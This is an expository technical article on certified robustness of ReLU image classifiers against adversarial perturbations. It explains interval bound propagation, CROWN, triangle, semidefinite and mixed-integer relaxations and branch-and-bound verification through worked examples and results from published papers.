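# Training neural networks so that a relaxed certifier can prove their robustness

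## What a robustness certificate proves and two ways to compute one

A neural network that classifies images can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that looks identical to a person. Researchers call such copies adversarial examples and have studied them closely since 2013. The evidence for many defences comes from tests in which the designers attack their own network and report how often the attack fails. A robustness certificate is stronger evidence because it is a mathematical proof that no change up to a stated size alters the network's answer at a given input.

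Programs that produce such proofs are called verifiers or certifiers. An exact verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, but on a large network it can take impractically long. A relaxed certifier is fast because it works with a simplified outer approximation of the network, but it usually proves little about a network trained without regard to it. Certified training adjusts the network's weights until the relaxed certifier succeeds. Researchers have developed and compared these methods mostly on image classifiers built from ReLU units, which compute ReLU(a) = max(0, a) for an input a.

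### The property and the margin

Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and let y be its true class. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change that an adversary may make to any one of these numbers. The images within the adversary's reach form a box around x,

B(x) = {x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i},

which mathematicians call a ball in the l-infinity norm. With ε = 2/255, every colour value may move two brightness levels up or down on a scale of 255. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so even the changes by whole levels yield up to 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Nobody can check them one at a time.

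The network computes one score z for each class and answers with the class whose score is highest. The margin against another class j is the difference mⱼ(x′) = z_y(x′) − zⱼ(x′), and the answer is right when every margin is positive. The network is robust at x if this holds throughout the box:

min over x′ in B(x) of mⱼ(x′) > 0, for every class j ≠ y.

A certifier does not need the minimum itself. Any number that provably lies below the minimum will do, provided that it is positive. (Some papers subtract the scores the other way round and look for an upper bound below zero, which comes to the same thing.)

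The guarantee applies only to one image and one box. It does not cover other images or a rotated copy of this one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the ball as a threat model, which is useful because it makes the adversary's power explicit, but warns against treating it as a full theory of what looks similar to people.

### Clean, empirical and certified accuracy

Papers report three figures for a network, all of them shares of the same test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share on which a stated attack finds no error. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which the certifier completes a proof within its time limit. What one would really like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of images on which the network is in fact robust,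 and the other figures only bracket it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy because certifiers are sound, meaning that they may fail to certify a robust input but never certify one that is not robust (Roth, 2021, *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*). Empirical robust accuracy cannot be lower than true robust accuracy because a robust input survives every attack, including the one used in the test. Suppose that a network classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, that an attack breaks 250 of these, and that a certifier proves 400 of them robust. Clean accuracy is then 80%, empirical robust accuracy 55% and certified accuracy 40%. The other 150 correctly classified images survive the attack, but the certifier cannot prove them robust.

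Attacks and certifiers can both give loose bounds on a network's robustness. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten eight attacked at ε = 0.1 with 200 gradient steps and ten random restarts. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight, but an exhaustive search found another image in the same box that it classified as a two. They also counted an image as attackable whenever their verifier ran out of time, so their certified figures may understate true robustness.

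### Adversarial training works on a lower bound

Adversarial training, the standard empirical defence, fits the network to the worst perturbed images that an attack can find. Behind it stands a min–max problem: choose the weights that minimise the average, over the training data, of

max over x′ in B(x) of L(x′, y),

where the loss L measures how badly the network does on x′. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which in terms of margins equals ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)) and grows as any margin falls.

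Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, so an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), approximates it. PGD starts at a random point in the box. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, moves every coordinate a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the box if it has left.

Every point that PGD visits lies in the box, so the loss there cannot exceed the maximum over the box. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and this bound can be small even when the worst-case loss is large. A loss built from a certifier's bounds is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

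### Exact verification and its cost

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, with output zero. Once the phase of every unit is fixed, the network is a single affine map, and a linear program can find the smallest margin among the inputs that produce those phases. An exact verifier could in principle do this for every combination of phases and take the smallest result, but *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that there are up to 2ᴺ combinations for N units. Only unstable ReLUs, whose input can be negative or positive within the box, add to this count, because a unit whose input keeps one sign throughout the box is already linear there.

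No clever reorganisation is likely to remove the exponential worst case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Their proof turns a logical formula of the type called 3-SAT, a list of clauses each demanding that at least one of three statements be true, into a network. One ReLU handles each clause by computing

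1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if any of the statements q is true and 0 if none is. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The output node adds up the clauses, so some input drives it to the full number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution, and further ReLUs keep the real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1. "Some image in this box has a negative margin" is a constraint of the same kind, and both Roth and Kaulen and colleagues treat exact robustness verification as equally hard.

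The theorem classifies the problem of finding a counterexample. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, but there is no known check that is always this quick for a proof that no counterexample exists.

In practice, the time exact verification takes depends heavily on the network. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) observe in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of one input on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 hidden units. Exact verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but Kaulen and colleagues say that hard instances still often can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation.

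### Relaxation

The other way to compute a certificate is inexact. A relaxed certifier replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger set that has a simpler shape, then finds the smallest margin in that larger set. If this margin is positive, the true smallest margin is positive too. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the point with the negative margin may be one that no image produces. Relaxed certifiers differ in the shape of the larger set.

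**Interval bound propagation (IBP)** uses boxes all the way. It carries a lower and an upper bound for every unit through the layers. For a layer that computes Wx + b, it is convenient to write the incoming box as a centre μ and a radius r. The outgoing box then has

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The absolute values are there because each incoming coordinate may deviate in either direction, and in the worst case every deviation pushes the output the same way. At a ReLU the rule is simpler still. The function never decreases, so IBP applies it to the lower bound and to the upper bound and has the new interval. Gowal and colleagues put the cost at about two ordinary passes through the network.

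They also merge the subtraction of the two scores into the last layer, which gives a tighter bound on the margin than bounding each score separately and then subtracting. Separate bounds would let each score take its worst value at a different point of the last hidden box. After the merge, the margin has a single row of weights, W_y − Wⱼ, so whatever the two rows share cancels before the rule takes absolute values.

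**The triangle relaxation** keeps the link between a unit's input and its output, which IBP drops. Take an unstable ReLU with input a between l < 0 and u > 0, and output h. The smallest convex region that contains the graph of the function is a triangle with three sides:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, and h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

Roth traces this relaxation to Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). All three conditions are linear, so finding the smallest margin becomes one linear program over the entire network. The relaxation is loose because of the triangle's area, |l|u/2, which shrinks to zero as the unit approaches stability, with either l or u near zero. However, solving linear programs of this size for every unit and every image is slow.

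**CROWN**, the method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids the linear program by keeping only one line below the ReLU and one above. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line is h = αa, which is a valid bound for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN uses α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, whichever leaves less area between the lower line and the ReLU.

The computation then runs backwards from the margin, which is a linear expression in the outputs of the last hidden layer. To bound it from below, CROWN replaces each output that has a positive coefficient by its lower line and each output that has a negative coefficient by its upper line. The result is linear in the inputs of those units, hence linear in the outputs of the layer before, and the same replacement applies again. At the end the margin has a lower bound of the form c·x′ + d, directly in terms of the image. Over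 the box its minimum is

c·x − ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …) + d,

with no optimisation left to do.

The lines at each layer depend on l and u, so CROWN must first run the same procedure for all earlier layers. For a network with k layers of n units each, the total computation grows as k²n³. Zhang and colleagues certified networks of more than 10,000 units in about a minute per input on one processor core. CROWN improves on IBP because it combines the weights of successive layers before it takes absolute values. As Roth points out, this lets positive and negative contributions of the same pixel cancel. IBP takes absolute values at every layer, which prevents this cancellation.

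### A network with two hidden units

A small example shows how far the methods can differ. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], a box with centre 0 and radius 1. The network has two hidden units and one margin:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

When both units are active, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. The smallest margin is therefore 0.5, so the network is robust on the whole box.

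IBP cannot show it. The weights into the hidden units are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so |W|r gives radius 2 for both, and each unit's input lies in [−2, 2]. After the ReLU, each output lies in [0, 2], so the lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. But h₁ reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1), so IBP has combined two worst cases that no single input produces together. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, draw a similar one-layer network over the same box. There the wrong class's score always stays at least 0.3 below the right one's, but the IBP bound allows it to be 0.6 higher.

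The triangle relaxation does better and still fails. With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper side of each triangle is h ≤ a/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

so m ≥ −0.5. The input x₂ has cancelled, which accounts for the improvement over IBP. What remains is the slack in the triangles: at the point (1, 0) both units really output 1, but the relaxation admits 1.5 for each. CROWN arrives at the same −0.5, since both outputs enter m with a negative coefficient and it therefore uses exactly these two upper lines.

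CROWN's upper bound on m is looser than IBP's. It uses the lower lines, here with slope 1, and comes to 4.5, whereas IBP gives the exact value of 2.5. A robustness proof needs only the lower bound on m.

The slack exists because the triangle relaxation treats each unit separately. Roth describes relaxations that handle groups of units jointly. A joint relaxation of h₁ and h₂ over the inputs that can occur together would give exactly 0.5. However, a group of k unstable units has up to 2ᵏ combinations of phases to describe.

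Attacks can also go wrong on this network, by underestimating the worst-case loss. On the quarter of the box where x₁ ≤ −|x₂|, both units output zero, so the gradient is zero and a PGD run that starts inside this region never moves. It ends with a margin of 2.5 and a loss of ln(1 + e^(−2.5)) ≈ 0.08, while the worst-case loss is 0.47 and the loss at the IBP bound is 1.70. A few random restarts fix this in two dimensions, but with thousands of pixels and many layers, nobody can tell from the attack alone whether it has missed an input with a higher loss.

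### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns a relaxed certifier into an exact one by applying it to smaller and smaller pieces of the problem. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes the procedure. If the lower bound on the margin is positive for a piece, that piece is finished. If the verifier finds an input with a negative margin, which is a counterexample, it stops. Otherwise it splits the piece in two and bounds each half. Verifiers for ReLU networks usually split an unstable ReLU into its two phases, because splitting the range of an input makes little progress when there are thousands of pixels. The ReLU is linear in each half, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation.

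On the two-unit network, the search begins with the bound of −0.5, which the relaxed solution attains at the input (1, 0). The verifier looks for a counterexample by running the real network at that input, a common method described in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021). The real margin there is 0.5, so the input is not a counterexample. The negative bound does not prove robustness either, so the verifier splits h₁.

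- Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, h₁ is zero. Since h₂ is at most 2, m ≥ 0.5. This case is closed, and h₂ never needs splitting.
- Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, but the triangle for h₂ still admits an output of 1 at the corner (1, 1), where the true output is 0. The bound is −0.5 once more, and the verifier has to split h₂ as well.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then m = 2.5 − 2x₁ ≥ 0.5.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then m = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5.

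Three cases cover the box, each with a bound of 0.5, so the proof is complete. Full enumeration would have taken four. The saving can be much larger on a real network, where closing a branch early removes every combination of phases below it. The verifier's speed depends on how often this happens, which in turn depends on how tight the relaxation is and which ReLU is split. To choose the ReLU, *Improved Branch and Bound* uses a quick estimate of how much each split would raise the bound, while *Learning to Split* trains a policy by reinforcement learning. In the worst case, the search still visits exponentially many pieces.

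### The same robustness with other weights

Now compare a second network on the same box, with margin

m′ = 2.5 − ReLU(2x₁).

Its smallest value is also 0.5, at x₁ = 1. The input of its one ReLU lies in [−2, 2] and the output in [0, 2], so IBP obtains m′ ≥ 0.5, which is exact. The two networks have the same margin at the centre of the box and the same worst case. IBP, the relaxation that takes the least computation, can certify this network, but both relaxations fail on the other, which needs a search.

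A continuous path joins the two networks. Let the hidden units be ReLU(x₁ + t·x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − t·x₂), with m as before. At t = 1 this is the first network, and at t = 0 both units equal ReLU(x₁) and the margin is m′. The true minimum is 0.5 for every t between 0 and 1, but the IBP bound is 0.5 − 2t and the triangle bound is 0.5 − t. IBP therefore succeeds when t < 0.25, and the triangle relaxation succeeds when t < 0.5.

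Certifiability therefore depends on the weights, which training can change, as well as on robustness. Adversarial training does not push t towards zero, because the contributions of t from the two units cancel at the true worst-case inputs, where x₁ = 1, and the loss there is constant in t for t between 0 and 1. The IBP bound rises by 2 for each unit decrease in t, so a loss that includes this bound does push t towards zero.

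## Why a relaxed certifier fails on a network not trained for it

The triangle relaxation introduces errors only at unstable ReLUs. If the input of such a unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the gap between the top side of the triangle and the function is widest at zero, where it measures

u|l|/(u + |l|),

which is half of u when the interval is symmetric. The later layers multiply these gaps by their weights, and the results add up in the margin. A certifier can absorb a few of them, but with hundreds of unstable units the total can easily exceed the true margin, and then the proof fails.

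*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) compares the relaxed bound on the sum of a layer's outputs with the true maximum when the weights are random. The layer has d inputs, each between −1 and 1, and m hidden units whose weights are +1 or −1 at random. Each unit's input ranges over [−d, d], so the triangle relaxation allows every unit an output of d/2 even when all the layer's inputs are zero and the true outputs are therefore zero. The relaxed bound is therefore at least md/2. With high probability, the true sum stays below a constant times m√d + d√m, because no input can line up with many random weight vectors at once. If the layer has as many units as inputs, the relaxed bound exceeds the true maximum by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √d.

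Depth makes this worse, because slack in one layer can create unstable units in the next. Let h₁ and h₂ be the hidden units of the two-unit network above. Their sum never exceeds 2, but the triangle relaxation allows it to reach 3. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2.4). Its true input is never above −0.4, so it always outputs zero. But the relaxed upper bound on its input is 0.6, so the certifier has to treat the unit as unstable and allow outputs of up to 0.6, which the following layer then multiplies by its weights. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists this recursion among the sources of looseness. It adds that the intervals for a layer form a box, which discards correlations between the layer's units.

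Neither ordinary training nor adversarial training directly reduces these errors. Both compute the loss at individual images, where every ReLU has one output, so the loss does not include the bounds l and u.

### Certified accuracy after ordinary and adversarial training

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, measured how much several relaxations prove about networks that had no certified training. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), ran each certifier at 100 radii, and calculated the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Divided by 100, because they measure accuracy in percent, this area is the average radius up to which the certifier succeeds on a test image. A misclassified image counts as zero, and the average stops at the largest radius tested.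 For four of their convolutional networks the averages are:

| Network | IBP | CROWN with IBP intervals | CROWN | Largest radius tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, PGD training at 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.042 | 0.098 | 0.15 |
| MNIST, PGD training at 0.3 | 0.019 | 0.089 | 0.228 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.07 |

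The certifier in the middle column uses CROWN for the margin but takes the intervals of the hidden units from IBP. Its final step is the same as CROWN's, so the two columns differ only because its hidden-layer intervals are wider. On the network trained at 0.3, the wider intervals reduce the average radius by more than half. On CIFAR-10, even CROWN's average radius is below one brightness level.

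Adversarial training raises CROWN's average on MNIST from 0.034 to 0.228, but mostly through gains at small radii, where few ReLUs are unstable. At ε = 0.3, the radius of the training attack, the network classifies 91.0% of the test images correctly under PGD, but CROWN proves only 11.9% robust, and no other relaxation in the comparison does better. After certified training, the same architecture reaches a certified accuracy between 69.8% and 86.8% at this radius, depending on the relaxation.

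### Certificates tested on each other's networks

Training a network for one certifier does not make it easy for another to certify. In 2018, two competing certificates each had their own training method. One, from earlier work by Raghunathan and colleagues, bounds how fast the margin can change anywhere in the input space and applies only to networks with one hidden layer. The other is the linear program of the triangle relaxation, whose dual Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used for training. Raghunathan and colleagues tested both certificates and a new semidefinite one on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1.

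They used three networks. Two have a single hidden layer of 500 units, and each of these came from one of the rival training methods. Wong and Kolter supplied the weights of theirs. The remaining network has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and went through PGD training at ε = 0.3. In terms of certified accuracy, the results were:

| | Trained on the gradient bound | Trained on the linear program's dual | PGD-trained |
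|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical robust accuracy (PGD) | 85% | 82% | 91% |
| Gradient certificate | 65% | 7% | not applicable |
| Linear program | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| Semidefinite certificate | 80% | 80% | 82% |

All three networks resist the attack about equally well, so differences in robustness explain little of why the first two certificates fail. The linear program is tight when few ReLUs switch phase within the box. In the box around a typical input, 20% of the hidden units switch in the network that Wong and Kolter trained, and 75% in the network with the gradient penalty. The gradient certificate has to hold over the entire input space, but a network can have small gradients near real images and large ones elsewhere.

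With a single hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every ReLU input, so the linear program's 3% is due to the triangle relaxation alone, with no error accumulated over layers. On the PGD-trained network, Raghunathan and colleagues also used interval arithmetic for the deeper layers, where its bounds are loose, so the 0% probably understates what the triangle relaxation can prove for that network.

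### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues measured how much a certifier could gain from the best bounds of this kind. Their framework covers every method that replaces each nonlinear layer separately with a convex set of input–output pairs. For a ReLU with a given input interval, the smallest such set is the triangle. The framework includes IBP, CROWN, Wong and Kolter's method, and several others that differ in which lines they draw and how they compute the intervals. None of them can obtain a better bound than the linear program that uses all three sides of each triangle and the best intervals the same relaxation yields.

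Some certifiers work on the dual problem: they attach a multiplier to each constraint and search for the multipliers that give the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound found this way equals the optimum of the relaxed problem, even when the dual is built from the original network. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

To find out where the limit lies in practice, they computed it. For every hidden unit, layer by layer, they solved one linear program for the lower bound on its input and another for the upper bound, and then one more for each wrong class. The experiments ran on a cluster with 1,000 nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years. For comparison they ran Wong and Kolter's fast algorithm, which sets the multipliers by a rule instead of optimising them. These are some of the results on MNIST, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units:

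| Training and test radius | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy (PGD) | Certified, optimal linear program | Certified, fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 98.0% | 79.6% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 98.4% | 93.9% | 76.7% | 66.9% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 96.7% | 84.1% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| Wong and Kolter, 0.1 | 95.9% | 86.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

On the network with PGD training at 0.1, full optimisation raises certified accuracy by ten points but still leaves it 46 points below accuracy under attack. Most of this gap comes from the relaxation rather than a weak attack, because an exact solver given an hour per image proved 65.6% of the images robust. On the network trained by Wong and Kolter's method, the exact solver finished on every image and found a true robust accuracy of 85.6%, less than three points above what the optimal linear program certified.

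Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest radius that each method could certify, on a wider range of networks that included convolutional ones. Because this took a lot of computation, they used only ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. On MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, the smallest radius at which a PGD attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. With Wong and Kolter's training, the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, it was between 1.5 and 2 for every network.

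The limit is a theorem, but the evidence that existing methods were already close to it comes from experiments, mostly on small networks. A later program, β-CROWN, has certified more images than a triangle-based linear program on ordinarily trained networks. This does not contradict the theorem because, as Jovanović and colleagues explain, β-CROWN optimised the intervals of the hidden layers in that comparison, while the linear program received fixed ones. When both use the same fixed intervals, β-CROWN cannot produce a better bound than the linear program.

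The barrier limits how much this family of certifiers can prove about a given network. Training may still find another network on which the bounds are tight, as Salman and colleagues point out. Their framework also excludes relaxations that treat several quantities jointly, which most attempts to certify networks without special training have used.

### Relaxing a unit together with its inputs

The triangle relaxes a ReLU as a function of its input a alone. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, instead relax the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, as a function of all the units in the previous layer. This gives the exact answer on the two-unit network above. Since x₁ is at most 1, the unit h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) satisfies h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) satisfies h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. So h₁ + h₂ is at most 2, and the margin is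 at least 0.5, whereas the triangle gave a lower bound of −0.5.

A unit with many inputs can have exponentially many of these inequalities, so the two algorithms in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* add them only as needed. On a public collection of test networks, the faster one did better than any method limited by the barrier could.

The multi-neuron relaxations that Roth describes, which treat groups of units jointly, also fall outside the framework of Salman and colleagues. Large groups require a lot of computation, and choosing which units to group is a separate problem, since a layer of 500 units contains 124,750 pairs. Jovanović and colleagues leave multi-neuron relaxations out of their comparison because they consider the computation prohibitive.

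### Semidefinite relaxation

The semidefinite certificate of Raghunathan and colleagues starts from another way of writing a ReLU. The output h for an input a is the only number that satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, and h(h − a) = 0.

The last condition contains products, which a linear program cannot handle. The relaxation therefore introduces a variable for the product of each pair of quantities in the network (pixels and hidden outputs) and arranges these variables in a matrix. If the variables equal the true products, the matrix has rank one. The relaxation drops the rank condition and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which means that its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors. Each quantity in the network then corresponds to a vector, and its relaxed value is the component of that vector along a fixed unit vector e.

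Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the effect with the same pair of units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The condition h(h − a) = 0 places the vector h on a sphere that has the vector a as a diameter, so the component of h along e is at most (a·e + |a|)/2. Adding the two units gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁·e + (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/2.

The vectors x₁ and x₂ have length at most 1, so the first term is at most 1. The squares of the two lengths in the bracket add up to at most 4, so the second term is at most √2. The sum is therefore at most 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, and the margin is at least 0.09. This bound is well below the true margin of 0.5, but it is positive, so the proof succeeds.

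The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the linear program grows with the size of the layer. In the random layer described earlier, the semidefinite bound stays below a constant times m√d + d√m, while the linear program's is at least md/2. On the three MNIST networks, none of which was trained with this relaxation, it certified 80%, 80% and 82% of images. On the two with certified training, it did better than the certificate each was trained for. Many of the images it failed to certify on the PGD-trained network may not be robust. Their average margin after the PGD attack was 1.2, compared with 4.5 for the certified images.

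The semidefinite relaxation took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with about 5 for the linear program. It also needs intervals for the hidden units; without them, it certified fewer than 10% of the images. Raghunathan and colleagues did not apply it to convolutional networks because the solvers of the time could not handle problems of that size.

Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, reduce the computation that the semidefinite relaxation needs. For a classifier with 784 pixels and 200 ReLUs, the relaxation uses a matrix with about a million entries. They write this matrix as UUᵀ, where U has the same number of rows but at most ten columns in their experiments. The matrix is then automatically positive semidefinite, but the problem is no longer convex, so a solver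 may stop at a suboptimal solution. Such a solution weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, because they compute the certificate from the multipliers of the dual problem, and any admissible multipliers give a valid lower bound.

Tests of the low-rank method used the two-layer networks of Salman and colleagues and the first 1,000 images that each network classified correctly. The main result is for perturbations bounded in l2 norm, or Euclidean length. On the PGD-trained network at l2 radius 1.0, the attack failed on 774 images, and the low-rank method certified 762. The optimal linear program certified 209, and α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that won the international verification competition in 2021 and 2022, certified 672.

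The l-infinity results for the same network are less favourable to the low-rank method. At ε = 0.1, the attack failed on 831 images. The low-rank method certified 791 of them at 87 seconds per image, against 314 for the optimal linear program at 16 seconds, so it gets past the barrier. But α,β-CROWN also certified 791, at 2 seconds per image, and at ε = 0.15 it certified 535 images to the low-rank method's 484. On the network with ordinary training, the low-rank method certified slightly more images than α,β-CROWN, 729 to 713 at ε = 0.03, but took about nine times as long. In tests with four, six and nine hidden layers of 100 units, its bounds became loose with depth unless Chiu and Zhang used the linear program to compute intervals for the hidden units.

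### SDP-CROWN and larger networks

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for semidefinite methods at about 10,000 units, even with specialised solvers and hardware acceleration. Its method avoids the large matrix and uses semidefinite reasoning only to improve the lines in CROWN. It addresses l2 perturbations, for which ordinary bound propagation is unusually loose. CROWN constructs its lines for a box, so it must first enclose the l2 ball in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of coordinates.

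A layer of n ReLUs whose inputs lie in a ball of radius ρ around zero shows what this costs. On the enclosing box, the upper lines of the triangles give

Σ ReLU(xᵢ) ≤ ½ Σ xᵢ + nρ/2.

Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, and the absolute values of the n coordinates of any point in the ball add up to at most √n·ρ, the last term can shrink to √n·ρ/2. For 10,000 units it falls from 5,000ρ to 50ρ. SDP-CROWN generalises this correction by keeping the slopes CROWN found and recomputing the constant term for the ball, which adds one parameter per layer to optimise.

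Chiu and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional and three fully connected layers, 65,000 units and 2.47 million parameters. It certified 63.5% of the images, taking 73 seconds per image. α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimises the slopes of the lower lines, certified 2.5%, and two verifiers that add branch and bound reached 5% and 6% in up to 289 seconds. A much simpler method, which multiplies the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance, certified 47.5% in negligible time. That method only works if the product is small, so the network was probably much easier to certify in the l2 norm than an arbitrary network of its size.

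An l-infinity perturbation set is already a box, so SDP-CROWN has no enlargement at the input to undo. Raghunathan et al. and Chiu and Zhang obtained l-infinity results with semidefinite methods, but only for fully connected MNIST networks with at most 900 hidden units. The network on which SDP-CROWN succeeded is more than fifty times as large.

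## The first option: adversarial training followed by exact verification

An exact verifier keeps splitting the problem until the bounds are tight enough, so it isn't limited by a fixed relaxation. A designer could therefore train a network adversarially, without considering certifiers, and then use an exact verifier to prove its robustness.

One advantage of this option is that an exact verifier accepts any network, so the designer needs no matching training method, unlike with the two rival certificates that failed on each other's networks. Given enough time, an exact verifier also proves the robustness of every robust image. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) computed the exact size of the smallest harmful perturbation for MNIST images and compared it with what relaxed certifiers could guarantee. Under l-infinity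 perturbations, the best guarantee was less than half of the exact value, even though the networks were small. If too many images remain undecided, the user of an exact verifier can raise the time limit, but extra time doesn't help a relaxed certifier with fixed bounds.

The network also keeps the accuracy that adversarial training gave it. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for ε = 8/255. The adversarially trained network classified 78.16% of the clean test images correctly, while one with certified training reached 55.13%, even with the adversarially trained network as its teacher. If an exact verifier could handle the adversarially trained network, this 23-percentage-point loss would be unnecessary.

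### A ReLU as a mixed-integer constraint

Tjeng and colleagues write the verification problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. Take a ReLU with input a between l < 0 and u > 0, and output h. The encoding adds a variable p for the phase of the unit, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ a − l(1 − p), and h ≤ u·p.

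When p = 0, the last inequality forces h to be zero, and a cannot be positive because h ≥ a. When p = 1, the third inequality becomes h ≤ a, so h equals a, and a cannot be negative because h ≥ 0. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

If p can take any value between 0 and 1, the encoding becomes the triangle relaxation. The smallest p that satisfies the last inequality is h/u, and substituting it into the third gives h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), the top side of the triangle. A mixed-integer solver starts from this relaxation and fixes the phase variables at 0 or 1 one at a time, so it is doing branch and bound. The program for the two-unit network from the first section has two phase variables, and fixing the first produces the same two cases as splitting h₁.

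The rest of the program consists of the box around the image, the linear layers, and the condition that some wrong class scores higher than the true one. A solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the network is robust at that image.

### How bounds remove binary variables

A ReLU needs a phase variable only if it is unstable, so tighter intervals remove variables from the search. They also shrink the triangle relaxations that the solver starts from for the ReLUs that are still unstable.

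Tight intervals take time to compute, however, so the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues first calculates each interval with interval arithmetic, which is fast. If the interval settles the sign of a unit's input, the verifier stops there, because a tighter bound would not improve the program. It solves linear programs to tighten the intervals only for the remaining units. It also drops any wrong class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class.

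These steps greatly affect verification time. The verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image on a convolutional MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's certified method, and at least half of the images required no search. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the intervals over all valid images, rather than only those in the box around the image being verified, the average rose to 58 seconds.

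### Two adversarially trained MNIST networks

Tjeng and colleagues also verified two networks trained with PGD at ε = 0.1. One is fully connected, with two hidden layers of 200 units. The verifier reached a definite answer for all 10,000 test images, giving a true robust accuracy of 90.26%, whereas an earlier relaxed certificate had guaranteed only 84.59% for this network. PGD had missed counterexamples for 0.71% of the images. Verification took about ten hours on eight processor cores.

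The other network is convolutional, with 4,804 ReLUs and a clean accuracy of 99.04%. The verifier proved 92.79% of the images robust, found that 4.21% were not, and reached its 20-minute limit on the remaining 3%. The average time was 136 seconds, nearly forty times as long as on the network with the same architecture trained by Wong and Kolter's method.

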